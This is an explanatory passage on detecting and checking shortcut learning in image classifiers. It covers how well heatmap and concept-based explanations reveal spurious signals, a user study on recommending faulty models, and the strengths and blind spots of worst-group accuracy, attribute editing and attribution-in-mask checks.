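Explanation feedback depends on someone noticing the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to new images and calculated

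$$P\big(\text{prediction with signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without signal} \neq j\big)$$

where j is the class that had the signal in training. Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and models below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

They then compared each model's heatmaps for images containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the heatmaps are identical, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Each cell gives the similarity first for a model that relies on the tag, then for a normal model.

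| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag for both the normal model and the model that relied on it, so they were a poor guide to whether a model used the tag. On the dog photographs, input-gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the one that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

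TCAV, a concept-based test, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts. When they tested only for other concepts, the results for normal and shortcut-reliant models were too similar to tell apart.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. People who didn't know about possible shortcuts never clearly rejected the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected them, with a median rating of 2. The median was 3 with the other explanations and 4 with no explanation.

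*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure, based on information theory, that compares a network trained on contaminated data with one trained on clean data, but a practitioner usually has only the first.

Newer methods still need someone to propose the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* ranks image regions by how much they matter to the model, then compares this ranking with the one from a classifier trained to predict a sensitive attribute. It needs no masks, but it does need attribute labels to train that classifier. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, object that current concept-based methods test one concept at a time and flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with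 each other. The lipstick result from *BiasFlow* illustrates how hard such concepts are to separate.

### Three checks on a corrected model

The main ways to check a correction are to measure accuracy in each group, change the spurious attribute while keeping everything else fixed, and measure how much attribution falls inside the mask.

| Check | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm | Claim it can support |
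|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Reliance too weak to cause errors on the test images, and any shortcut that doesn't define the groups | A group that is difficult for other reasons | The model is accurate enough in every known group |
| Changing only the attribute | Other shortcuts, and forms of the attribute that nobody tried | Unrealistic edits, or an attribute that helps the model read the core feature | The model's output doesn't depend on this attribute |
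| Attribution inside the mask | Shortcuts outside the mask, and gradients that are zero only at the tested images | Visible objects that the model doesn't use as a shortcut | The penalty changed the attributions it was meant to change |

A hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe for patients in a rare group should measure its accuracy on that group. Even if the model's output stays the same when a patch appears, that doesn't help those patients if the model can't recognise their cancers.

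Showing that a model no longer uses a watermark requires testing it with the watermark added and removed. Deng and colleagues did this with networks trained on ImageNet images, half of which had an artificial watermark. An ERM network was 76.0% accurate on clean images and 52.6% on watermarked ones. With BFR, the figures were 76.0% and 75.6%, so the watermark had almost no effect on accuracy. This check doesn't need naturally occurring minority images, so it is useful when a group is empty.

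A test for shortcut use should measure changes in the predicted probability as well as changes in the predicted class. If the score $2x_1 + x_2$ from the opening example is passed through the logistic function, moving a landbird from land to water raises the predicted probability of "waterbird" from 5% to 27%. The predicted class stays the same, so the measure used by Adebayo and colleagues would be zero. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) instead counts the test images for which adding a pattern raises the probability of its associated class by more than a set amount. With this measure, it found that networks can learn a spurious pattern from just one to three examples in a training set of at least 50,000.

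*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that image-editing tests generally require domain expertise to choose what to change. For example, replacing the water behind a bird but not the light the water reflects onto the feathers could make a good model look faulty.

Attribution inside the mask is the weakest evidence about whether a shortcut remains, especially when training penalized that same attribution. It is more useful for choosing which parts of an image to edit.

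Some shortcuts, such as tumour grade, can be neither edited nor masked. The most practical way to check whether a model relies on one is to measure its accuracy within subgroups.
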